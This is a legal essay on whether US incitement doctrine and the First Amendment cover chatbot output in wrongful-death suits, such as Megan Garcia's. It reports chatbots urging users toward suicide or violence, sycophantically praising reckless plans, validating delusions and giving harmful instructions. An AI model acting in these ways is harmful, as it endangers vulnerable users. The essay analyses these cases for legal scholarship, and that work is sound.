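# Does incitement law fit harmful persuasion by chatbots?

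## The incitement test and how it enters a lawsuit over a chatbot

In United States law, incitement is advocacy that is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, protects most advocacy of lawbreaking but not incitement. The Supreme Court drew that line in 1969, in a case about a man addressing a rally, and its best-known later cases on incitement also concern people speaking to crowds. In the lawsuits now being brought over chatbots, no person wrote the words at issue. The plaintiffs say that a chatbot talked someone into suicide or violence, and they are suing the companies behind it, as Megan Garcia did after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide.

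### The test and three cases

Clarence Brandenburg led a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio. In 1964 he invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. Film of the rally shows twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a large cross with only the news crew present. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing the white race, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken." An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute that made it a crime to advocate violence as a means of political reform. The court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

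In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless that advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action." Lawyers divide this rule, known as the Brandenburg test, into four elements: the speaker must intend the result ("directed to"), and the result must be imminent, likely, and lawless. Speech that lacks any of the four remains protected.

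The decision made speech harder to punish. It overruled *Whitney v. California* (1927), which had let states outlaw the mere advocacy of violent political change. Prosecutors since the First World War had also relied on the idea that some words create a "clear and present danger," and Ohio still defended Brandenburg's conviction on that ground, according to Emerson Sykes's *In Defense of Brandenburg* (2019). Sykes is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Brandenburg. Drawing on an earlier case, the Court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group for violence and "steeling it to such action."

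The justices never applied their new test to Brandenburg's own speech. They struck down the statute because neither its text nor the trial judge's jury instructions distinguished mere advocacy from incitement. *In defense of fiery words*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, says that the Court found the speech too amorphous and the prospect of violence too remote. That is a fair guess at how the test would have come out, but it goes further than the opinion does. Later cases show how courts apply the test.

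*Hess v. Indiana* arose from an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970. Between 100 and 150 demonstrators had blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies were clearing it. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later" (or "again"). The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. The Indiana courts found that Hess had meant to incite the crowd to further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 1973. It said the remark at best counseled moderation for the present and at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time." Because two witnesses had testified that Hess did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular, the Court reasoned that he was not advocating any action in the normal sense of the word. It also found no evidence that he intended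 to produce *imminent* disorder and was likely to do so.

Three justices dissented. Justice Rehnquist thought that a loud remark made while facing a crowd could easily be an exhortation, that "later" might mean quite soon, and that the majority had substituted its own reading of the facts for the trial court's. His complaint is reasonable, but appellate judges still examine the record for themselves in speech cases, so a jury's finding of incitement is less secure than most jury findings.

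Nine years later, the Court applied the test in a suit for damages. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had voted in 1966 to boycott white merchants after local leaders gave no satisfactory answer to a list of demands for racial equality. Seventeen merchants sued in 1969. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in the state, was a principal organizer of the boycott. The trial judge found that, in one of several speeches about it, Evers told several hundred people that if anyone was caught going into the "racist stores," "we're gonna break your damn neck." The judge held 130 defendants jointly liable for about $1.25 million. Mississippi's highest court found 38 of them not liable and ordered the damages recalculated, but it upheld the liability of the rest.

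The U.S. Supreme Court, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), threw the judgment out. Its opinion matters more than the other two for chatbot suits, since those are also claims for damages over something another person went on to do. The Court described three theories on which Evers might have had to pay for the violence of others:

- He authorized, directed or ratified particular wrongful acts.
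- His speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and unlawful conduct in fact followed "within a reasonable period."
- His speeches were evidence that he had also given specific orders for violence or threats.

None of them fit. With one possible exception, the violence of 1966 came weeks or months after that year's speech, and the trial judge had found no violence after the speeches of 1969. Nothing apart from the speeches suggested that Evers had ordered any violence. The Court added that if violence had followed his strong language, whether he was liable would have been a "substantial question." The judgment against the NAACP also failed. An organization is liable for what its agents do within their authority and for conduct that it knows of and ratifies, and the Court found no evidence of either.

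Brandenburg, Hess and Evers all won, so their cases illustrate protected speech much better than they illustrate incitement. Commentators were already worried about this before chatbots came along. Sykes asks what intent, likelihood and imminence could mean for a post on social media, though he would keep the test. Viktoria Stojceski, in *The Brandenburg Test and Online Radicalism*, objects that the test assumes a clear causal link between speaker and audience and a distinct moment when advocacy sets off a crime. Chatbots ease one of these difficulties, though there is no longer a human speaker. Hess addressed nobody in particular, whereas a chatbot's reply goes to one identifiable person, and the conversation is usually logged.

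### Why a private suit raises a constitutional question

The First Amendment applies when a bereaved parent sues a company over the content of speech, even though the parent is not the government, because a court that orders a speaker to pay damages is enforcing state law. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner had won a libel verdict against the newspaper for printing a civil rights advertisement with several factual errors, and Alabama's highest court had upheld it on the ground that the First Amendment restrains only government. Damages can frighten speakers more than prosecution does. The Alabama award was a thousand times the largest fine available under the state's criminal libel statute, and it was imposed without the safeguards of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court also said that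 libel had "no talismanic immunity from constitutional limitations." By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who attacks the content of speech cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling the claim negligence or wrongful death.

The Court applied this to a sympathetic plaintiff in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of a Marine who died in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers." A jury awarded his father $2.9 million in compensatory damages and $8 million in punitive damages for emotional distress and related wrongs, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $2.1 million. The Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the father could recover none of the money. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that free speech can be a defense to a state tort claim, and that whether it succeeded here depended largely on whether the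 signs dealt with matters of public or private concern. The Court found that they dealt with public matters, so a jury's view that the picketing was "outrageous" could not override the protection for that speech.

The reasoning in *Snyder* somewhat helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases. The Court said that speech on purely private matters often gets weaker protection, because liability for it does not threaten public debate. One of its examples was a credit report sent to five subscribers. A chatbot's exchange with a user about that user's despair looks more like the credit report than the picketing in *Snyder*. But the Court did not say how much weaker the protection becomes, and a conversation that moves from the user's troubles to politics or religion would be harder to classify.

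In practice, the incitement test enters the lawsuit through the defense. The plaintiff brings an ordinary state-law claim, and the developer (the company that trains the model and offers it to the public) responds that the claim would punish speech. The developer usually argues this in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the suit at the start. The judge decides the motion as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. The plaintiff can reply that the chatbot's text is not speech in the constitutional sense, or that the claim concerns the product's design rather than what the text said. Alternatively, the plaintiff can accept that the text is speech and argue that it belongs to an unprotected category.

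An unprotected category is a kind of speech that the state may punish for its content. The Congressional Research Service, in *The First Amendment* (2024), lists eight: incitement, true threats, fighting words, defamation, fraud, obscenity, child pornography, and speech integral to criminal conduct. Most of these have little to do with a chatbot that urges its own user toward harm, since it has not threatened the user or damaged anyone's reputation. Incitement comes up first because it deals with words that move a listener to act. Speech integral to criminal conduct might cover some kinds of practical help with a crime. The categories also differ in the state of mind they require. Under *Sullivan*, a public official suing for libel must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Incitement requires specific intent, which means the speaker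 must have lawless action as a purpose.

The government can sometimes regulate speech outside the unprotected categories, but a law that does so based on content typically faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the restriction promotes a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so, as the Congressional Research Service defines the test in *Freedom of Speech and Press*. Preventing deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that open-ended jury awards are the least restrictive way to prevent them. In *Snyder*, the Court did not apply this test. It held that the verdict could not stand once it had found that the signs addressed public matters.

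A 2026 Supreme Court decision suggests that a private setting alone will not weaken the First Amendment's protection of speech. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who only talked with her clients, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning treatment intended to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, in the *Syracuse Law Review*, recounts that two lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. On March 31, the Court reversed 8–1, holding that the ban, as applied to Chiles, discriminated by viewpoint. It sent the case back for strict scrutiny, with what SCOTUSblog calls a strong hint that the law would fail. In his opinion, Justice Gorsuch stressed how few exceptions the Court has allowed to its suspicion of content-based rules, according to the Free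 Speech Center's summary of *Chiles v. Salazar*.

So one-to-one talk that aims to change how a vulnerable person thinks can receive very strong protection. It is uncertain how far that protection extends to chatbots. Colorado had banned one side of a disputed question in advance, whereas a wrongful death plaintiff seeks compensation after an injury, and Chiles was a person with her own views.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

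A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment (a "token") in its vocabulary is to come next. The model learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer has it predict each next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, and adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Right after pretraining, a model will continue almost any text with similar content and style, whether the text is a recipe or a violent manifesto.

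Alignment training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people pick the better of two replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. In another, a second model grades replies according to written principles. Company staff choose what to reward and what the chatbot should refuse, but these choices concern tendencies across millions of conversations. Training also has some effects that nobody chose. People often give high ratings to replies that agree with them, so training on those ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good.

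When a user sends a message, the model receives one long text. It usually begins with standing instructions from the developer, or from another company that has built an app on the model, which may set a persona, a tone and some rules. The conversation so far follows, sometimes with notes saved from earlier conversations. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This picking, called sampling, usually involves some randomness, so the same conversation run twice may produce different replies. Automatic filters may block some output, but normally no employee reads it before the user does. Many people have therefore influenced any given sentence, including the user, whose messages may fill most of the text that the model is continuing, but none of them composed it.

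### Four kinds of harmful output

Complaints about chatbots tend to use "encouraging" harm to cover several things that the law may treat differently. Persuasion is output that leads users to a belief or plan they did not have before, for example by arguing over several weeks that a certain official deserves to die. Encouragement pushes users toward something they are already considering, as when someone describes a plan to attack a coworker and the chatbot praises their courage and tells them to do it tonight. Instruction tells users how to carry out the harm, such as how to get a weapon past a guard. Validating a delusion means confirming a false belief, such as that a relative is poisoning the user's food, without urging any action.

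Encouragement comes closest to the speech the Brandenburg test describes, particularly when the reply names a time. Persuasion is also advocacy, but a gradual case for violence that names no date resembles the advocacy of action at an "indefinite future time" that the Court protected in Hess. Instruction fits less well, because directions can be neutral about whether anyone should follow them. A plaintiff could point to the Court's phrase about preparing a group for violent action, or turn to the category of speech integral to criminal conduct. Validation fits worst, because agreeing with a user that the food is poisoned advocates nothing in the normal sense, even if any psychiatrist could have predicted what the user would do next.

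Real conversations mix the four. A chatbot may confirm a user's delusion in March, answer a question about knives in April and write a single line of encouragement in May. A court would have to decide whether to apply the test to that line alone or to all three months of conversation.

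## Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

A court reaches the Brandenburg test only if the First Amendment would otherwise protect the chatbot's output. If the output is unprotected, a bereaved parent can bring an ordinary negligence claim without having to prove specific intent or imminence. Developers therefore have a reason to argue that their chatbots produce speech, and plaintiffs have a reason to deny it.

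Few people argue that the chatbot itself holds the right. The closest precedent is *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which a couple who exhibited a cat they said could talk challenged the city's demand that they buy a business license. In a footnote, the federal appeals court refused to consider whether the city had infringed the cat's freedom of speech, because the cat was not a "person" and could in any case "clearly speak for himself." *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) cites the footnote for a much broader proposition, that no binding American case has protected anything made without a human's significant, intentional involvement. The footnote is weak support for that, because it decides only that the cat has no constitutional rights. It leaves open the questions that matter for chatbots, which are whether an owner can speak through a talking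 cat and whether passers-by have a right to hear one.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, sketch three ways a human's right could cover a chatbot's output. The developer may be speaking through the model, the user may be speaking with the model as a tool, or the user may have a right to receive what the model produces. They lean toward protection but are much more confident about the rights of users than about those of developers. Which theory a court chooses matters for incitement because the Brandenburg test depends on what the speaker intended. The speaker is the developer under the first theory, the user under the second, and possibly no one under the third.

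### The developer as speaker

The argument for the developer starts from the settled law that companies have free speech rights and can exercise them by selecting and arranging material that other people wrote. The Supreme Court applied this to cable operators choosing channels in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) and, a year later in *Hurley*, to the organizers of a Boston St. Patrick's Day parade who had turned away a gay group. The disputed premise is that building a chatbot involves the same kind of selection. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that it does, because the company picks the training data, decides what the model should aim for and sets limits on what it will discuss, much as an editor shapes a newspaper.

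Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describe those choices in more detail in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which they submitted as outside advisers in Megan Garcia's lawsuit. The brief begins with ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote by hand. His rules made ELIZA ask about other relatives when a user mentioned "my mother," but about the father himself when a user mentioned "my father." ELIZA often quoted its users back to them, so Weizenbaum could not have known everything it would say. Developers today are less able to predict what their chatbots will say, but they still write long specifications of what a model should and should not say, and they tell human raters which replies to prefer. A company could, for instance, tell raters to reward replies that criticize abortion. CDT and EFF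 point out that the cable operators in *Turner* had a speech interest even though they did not control the exact message viewers received.

Barthold also appeals to how people react when a model's output offends them. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold takes this to show that people understood the pictures as opinions under Google's control. The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes and expect them to fix the problem, without thinking that brakes express opinions. Still, the comparison is imperfect, because Google's critics were objecting to a point of view they saw in the pictures.

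Peter Salib makes the main case against treating chatbot output as protected speech in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that laws to keep models from helping people make chemical weapons would fail if courts treated output as fully protected speech. His central premise is that people who communicate through software have something to say and work to make the software convey it. For example, in the game *Papers, Please*, the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. The game's designer can leave some encounters to chance, but has to keep out material that would contradict or obscure the game's point.

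The developer of a large language model wants a system that can say nearly anything. Almost all of the system's output will concern subjects its makers have never thought about, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, and some of it will contradict their opinions. Anthropic's model Claude told Salib that its favorite Beatle was Paul. If everyone at Anthropic preferred George, nobody there would call that answer a malfunction. Salib adds that a model needs an enormous and varied body of text to write coherently, and that the training that follows adjusts only broad traits. A model trained to hold Buddhist values would still talk about the weather and the history of the Yucatán.

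In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and that letting the audience take part in a story was nothing new. In its brief in the Garcia case, FIRE (2025) argues that a chatbot is interactive in the same way, especially when it plays a character from *Game of Thrones*, as the one in that case did. FIRE compares the conversations to choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction and to talking with an impersonator in costume.

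Salib would answer that game designers specify their messages in advance. That answer works well for a general assistant, but less well for a fictional character whose setting, temperament and manner of speaking somebody chose beforehand. Still, in both of FIRE's comparisons, fan fiction and impersonation, a person composes the words. No person composes a chatbot's individual lines, even if people designed its character.

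Garcia argued that the company had to show an intention behind the expression, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. The company replied that its characters produce "pure speech," which needs no intent to convey a particular message. This reply has decent support, since courts ask about an intended message mainly when deciding whether conduct, such as wearing an armband, is expression at all. In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, though nobody could state their message. Salib would therefore be asking for too much if he required a developer to have a specific message in mind. He could instead rely on the weaker premise that somebody must have meant to express something with these words, which developers find harder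 to rebut.

Barthold rejects even the weaker premise. He argues that if there is a human choice anywhere in the chain, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive. He notes that Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every view on the shelves. These examples do not fully support his argument, because Pollock could look at a canvas before showing it to anyone, and a human author wrote each book in the library. Usually nobody has written or read a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The newspaper comparison that Volokh and colleagues use has the same weakness. They say it should not matter whether a company shapes its content by tuning a model or by hiring reporters, but reporters have their own speech rights, which a newspaper can assert alongside its own. Salib argues that a corporation's speech rights come entirely from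 those of the people behind it, so a company cannot gain protection for words that none of those people can claim.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson concede much of this. They acknowledge that the developer theory may prove too much, since hiring decisions and budgets also influence what a company says, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects all of those. The legal scholar Dan Burk takes the opposite view, comparing AI output to patterns in clouds. The three authors find that too dismissive, because developers design models to produce text that people will understand. They call the developer's claim to unpredictable output a hard question and hope courts can avoid it by relying on users' rights.

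### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Barrett raised this difficulty in the Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not analyzed the laws properly, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules. In her concurrence, Barrett reasoned that if people at a platform decide which posts are unacceptable and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But if a platform asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a large language model work out what that means, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?"

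Justice Barrett left the question open. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the judge in Garcia's case nevertheless drew on Barrett's opinion in declining, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Barthold lists two other courts that have relied on the same passage and complains that they have turned a justice's musings into a rule. FIRE similarly objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. It also denies that developers hand over control in the way she imagined, because they have already trained the model in how to judge what it reads.

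FIRE is right that a lone concurrence is not binding, but Barrett's doubt is more serious for a chatbot than for the tool she described. Her tool sorted posts that people had written, so the feed contained protected speech whether or not the sorting was itself protected. A chatbot produces new text. If delegating the choice of what to delete weakens the human element, delegating the writing must weaken it further.

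In a less-discussed part of *Moody*, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to how users behave online and give them what they seem to want, regardless of any content standards the platform has. A sycophantic chatbot resembles such a feed. When it tells a user that a reckless plan is brave, it follows the user's apparent wishes, and it is hard to find an editorial judgment in the reply.

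### Whether alignment training makes the developer an author

The developer's best evidence that it authored a chatbot's replies is alignment training. Whether that evidence is enough depends on how closely a given reply follows from a person's decision.

Canned messages, such as a fixed refusal to discuss elections, are the clearest case. The company wrote them, so they are plainly its speech. In a slightly less direct case, cited by CDT and EFF, the chatbot on the social network X brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. They say programmers had instructed it to emphasize the subject. The programmers had chosen the message, though they did not write the sentences. Even Atkinson and colleagues, who think virtually none of a general-purpose model's output is protected, allow that output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce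 something distinct.

Most replies are different. For example, a developer trains a model to be kind, and months later it generates a kind reply to a stranger about a subject nobody at the company foresaw. Salib compares this to raising a child. A mother who can't stand Aunt Jennifer teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says, "I love Aunt Jennifer." Nobody takes the remark as the mother's message, even though her teaching helped to produce it.

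The comparison is weak because a developer has far more control over its model than a parent has over a child. The developer sells access to the model and can retrain it when customers complain. But control is a better reason to hold the developer responsible for the model's words than to treat it as their author. A delivery company can be liable for a driver's crash because it hired, trained and directed the driver, even though it wasn't driving. Similarly, a developer's control over its model may be a good reason to make it pay for harm, even if that control doesn't show that the developer was expressing itself.

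Both sides in the lawsuits have trouble staying consistent on this point. FIRE quotes Garcia's complaint, which blamed the defendants for "what they said to Sewell through their C.AI product." Her side thus blames the defendants as speakers while denying them protection as speakers. Developers have the opposite problem. Atkinson and colleagues observe that no large developer has claimed its model's output as its own speech, and that companies tend to disclaim it. Google, for example, tells users that suggestions from its Gemini model do not represent Google's views.

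The developer's claim that a chatbot's output is its own speech is weakest in the cases that end in litigation. CDT and EFF quote an OpenAI specification under which the company's model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, which is a good example of an editorial judgment. But if the model gives such steps anyway, the specification is evidence that OpenAI did not want to say them. The more care a developer can show it took over its model's values, the harder it is to describe a reply urging suicide as an expression of those values. Such a reply contradicts the only message the company can be shown to have chosen. This is a bigger problem for the claim than the reply's unpredictability, since artists often use chance.

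Salib says that training a model might be expressive even if the model's replies are not the trainer's speech. He doubts that it is, and compares the people who rate replies to factory workers rejecting faulty brake parts. If a state ordered every developer to train its models to praise the governor, the order would override the developer's own choice about values, no matter whose speech the individual replies are. A suit over one reply that the developer had tried to prevent would not override such a choice directly. It could do so indirectly, if the developer could avoid the next verdict only by retraining the model to stay away from whole subjects. Barthold makes this point about proposals to impose a duty of care on AI companies, arguing that when the product consists of speech, the duty is "a duty to censor."

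So alignment training gives developers a plausible interest in the values they choose, but only a weak claim to have written any particular sentence. The exception is a developer that deliberately trained a model to urge its users toward violence. That developer would be speaking through the model, but it would also have the intent that the Brandenburg test requires, so its claim to be a speaker would not help it much.

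### The user as speaker

Under the second theory, the model is a tool. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public because a recording lets them say something later, even though the camera itself expresses nothing. Volokh and colleagues put AI programs in the same group as cameras and voice recorders. If the First Amendment protects the tools people use to speak, and a chatbot is one, then a law restricting its output burdens the user's speech. The theory is convincing for many everyday uses. CDT and EFF give the examples of sermons, wedding vows and a polite email asking a neighbor to turn the music down.

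Salib thinks that even these examples mostly involve somebody else's words. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's because she wrote the poem. The haiku becomes Amber's own speech only if she reads it, likes it and recites it. GPT-4 actually wrote the poem at Salib's request, and he thinks the same reasoning applies. He accepts that users speak through a model when they ask it to repeat a text word for word, but he considers that use rare and odd. A law limiting what the model generates would leave users free to write or publish whatever they like.

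Salib probably undervalues the back-and-forth of drafting, in which a writer's own ideas may survive several rounds of revision by a model. But this dispute hardly matters in a case of harmful persuasion, because a person whom a chatbot talks into a crime is not composing a message for anyone. CDT and EFF try to extend the theory to such conversations by arguing that users can direct a chatbot without meaning to. They describe a journalist who was astonished when Microsoft's chatbot professed forbidden desires, although the journalist's prompts had in effect asked it to pretend to have them. Similarly, they say, a user who confides in a chatbot built to comfort people has implicitly asked for comfort.

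This accurately describes how chatbots work, but it is a poor account of authorship, because people do not normally express themselves through instructions they don't know they have given. It also implies, strangely, that a user whose chatbot tells him to kill himself has incited himself, and that a court has nobody else's intent to examine. The theory fits role-play better. FIRE notes that the user of a character chatbot helps to develop the storyline, and someone who has spent weeks building a story has some claim to it. That claim would weigh heavily against a state ban on such stories, but much less against a lawsuit by the user's own family.

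### The user as listener

The third theory does not need an author. Volokh and colleagues call it the strongest argument for protection, and it has three premises:

- The First Amendment protects the interests of an audience as well as those of a speaker.
- An audience keeps its right even when the source has none.
- Readers can gain from AI output at least as much as they gain from other material that courts protect largely for the audience's sake, such as advertising and foreign propaganda.

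Volokh and colleagues rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) for the second premise. A federal law had the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda, such as Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's rights, without relying on any right of the foreign sender. Volokh and colleagues add the example of dead authors. Courts have said that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet a ban on Machiavelli would violate the rights of people who want to read him.

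Supporters of this theory mostly worry about censorship. EFF warns that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. FIRE imagines the government ordering every chatbot to omit the Tuskegee Airmen from its account of military history. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, partly because of listeners' interests, but argues that the doctrine has drifted from its democratic purposes. The Garcia decision alarmed supporters, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a mistake.

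Some opponents of the theory argue that a chatbot's output contains no speech for a listener to receive. The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik hold that the right to hear extends only to communications that humans generate. Atkinson and colleagues quote them as stressing that the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech," and that only humans can be free. Atkinson and colleagues add that speech depends on intention. A scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not speech, but a black armband worn to protest a war is, because a person means something by it. On their view, a model means nothing by its output, so there is no speech for anyone to hear. Likewise, a city may remove a large rock from a park even if a visitor finds that it conveys something profound about life.

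Their argument rests partly on claims about what models lack, such as any idea of what the user believes, and such claims tend to become outdated quickly. But it also requires speech to have a human origin, so their legal conclusion would still hold for a more capable model. The law clinic at the University of Colorado argued similarly in a brief for three youth organizations in the Garcia case. Student attorney Neven Grigic summarizes the brief in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. According to that summary, the clinic argued that output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because a model generates it by statistical methods. It added that copyright law does not protect works that no human made, and that the First Amendment should not either.

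The copyright comparison is weak. Copyright is meant to reward authors, so it excludes bare facts, yet the Supreme Court has treated facts as speech. The rock argument is better, but a viewer supplies all of the rock's meaning, while an English sentence means roughly the same thing to every competent reader, even one who doesn't know a machine produced it. Mei more usefully distinguishes systems that help with a task, such as car alarms and GPS routing, from output that conveys ideas. Chatbots do both, but their replies in harmful persuasion cases clearly convey ideas.

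FIRE also argues against the claim that chatbot output is not speech at all by pointing to defamation. People are already suing developers over false statements chatbots have made about them, and text that is not speech cannot defame anyone. This is a fair challenge to Atkinson and colleagues, but it does not apply to Salib, who accepts that output may well be speech and denies only that the speaker has First Amendment rights.

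Salib himself argues that when a speaker has no rights, the audience's right to listen is real but easy to overcome. He infers this from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford and the government refused to let him into the country. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. But it did not apply strict scrutiny, even though the government was acting under a law aimed at advocates of communism. It required only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that *Mandel* was an immigration case, an area in which courts defer heavily to the government. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, in which the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organizer who was already in the United States and so had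 speech rights of his own.

*Bridges* shows that courts do not always defer to the government in immigration cases. But *Lamont* fits chatbots better than *Bridges* or *Mandel* because it concerned reading a text rather than admitting a person, and the addressee won on his rights alone. Even Barthold, whose paper lists eight Supreme Court decisions in favor of a right to receive information, calls *Mandel* "a wash" and admits that one of the eight, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), is partly about privacy in the home. The law therefore supports a right to receive chatbot output but does not make clear how strong that right is. In nearly all of these cases, the government had singled out ideas or speakers that it disliked. No court in these cases considered whether an audience's right blocks compensation for an audience member whom the words helped to kill.

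The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Salib would still let courts strike down some restrictions on output, under looser tests than strict scrutiny. Atkinson and colleagues say users have "either weak or no" right to receive that output. One of the Colorado clinic's clients took the most cautious position, in Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), arguing that the question is new and untested, so a court should let the parties gather evidence before answering it. That is sensible at least for the developer's claim, since how closely a company directs a particular character is a question of fact.

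### What the intent element is for if only listeners have rights

If the listener theory is the best one, it creates a problem for the intent element of the Brandenburg test. Courts and scholars usually defend that element as a way to protect speakers. Requiring specific intent reassures people who would otherwise keep quiet about politics for fear of being punished for what an audience might do. The Supreme Court gave this explanation in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a threats case, where it said that a strong intent requirement keeps incitement prosecutions from spreading to political dissent, either directly or by frightening dissenters. A model has no opinions to hold back out of fear, so if the developer is not speaking either, it is unclear whom the intent element protects.

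*Smith v. California* (1959) suggests an answer. Los Angeles had made it a crime for booksellers to stock obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. Obscenity is not protected speech, but the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers facing that risk would stock only books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books as well. Barthold applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that pressure on the company restricts what the public can read. Developers, like booksellers, cannot inspect everything they supply. Salib himself says that the methods for controlling output are imprecise, so an effective law against the most dangerous chemical recipes would need a "buffer zone" covering much milder ones. A developer that had to pay whenever a conversation ended badly might well train its model to refuse any discussion of suicide or political violence,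 including discussions that help people.

This gives a mental-state requirement some purpose even when no speaker has rights, but it does not justify the particular one in the Brandenburg test. In *Smith*, the Court objected to liability without any knowledge. It declined to say what state of mind the Constitution requires, and it did not say that a bookseller must want to corrupt readers. A rule based on recklessness, or perhaps even negligence, would also spare a developer that had taken proper care. Whether such a rule would leave enough room for useful conversations depends on how developers respond to legal risk, and the answer may differ for a speaker at a rally.

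The listener theory also undermines the reason for caring about intent. Its supporters say that only a text's value to the reader counts, not its origin. Two identical messages have the same value to the reader even if the person behind one of them hoped for a killing. If origin is irrelevant to whether a text is protected, it is hard to see why its producer's purpose should decide whether it loses that protection. A consistent listener-based test would look at what the words urge, how soon they urge it, and what effect they are likely to have.

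Whose right the developer is asserting also matters. In a wrongful death suit, the developer invokes users' rights against a user's family. Other users have an interest in a chatbot that can talk frankly about death or revolution, and a verdict against the developer might take that away. But they have very little interest in receiving a message that tells one particular person to act tonight. A developer that wants the full protection of the intent element would do better to claim the words as its own, but it would then have to explain why it said them.

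## Which harms count as incitement, from violent crime to suicide

The incitement test removes protection only from advocacy of "lawless action," whoever counts as the speaker. The Supreme Court had no difficulty with that requirement in the cases that shaped the test, because Brandenburg, Hess and Evers had all talked of acts that would have been crimes. A chatbot that urges a user to attack a coworker also urges a crime. But many of the deaths now in dispute are suicides, and suicide is not a crime in most of the United States.

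Taken literally, the element would let a state use the incitement exception to punish a man who urges a crowd to trespass immediately, but not a man who urges a teenager to die immediately. Yet the vast majority of states condemn or criminalize urging suicide, as Zhang (2019) notes in *If Words Can Kill How Should Criminal Law Intervene*. Zhang adds that the Supreme Court had never considered whether a ban on assisting suicide violates the right to free speech. Lower courts disagree on the question.

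### Suicides and accidents blamed on media

In October 1984, nineteen-year-old John McCollum killed himself after an evening of listening to records by the heavy metal singer Ozzy Osbourne. He had serious emotional problems and a history of alcohol abuse. His family sued Osbourne and CBS Records, pointing in particular to a song called "Suicide Solution" and to half-hidden lyrics in its instrumental break. They alleged negligence, product liability and incitement over several versions of the complaint.

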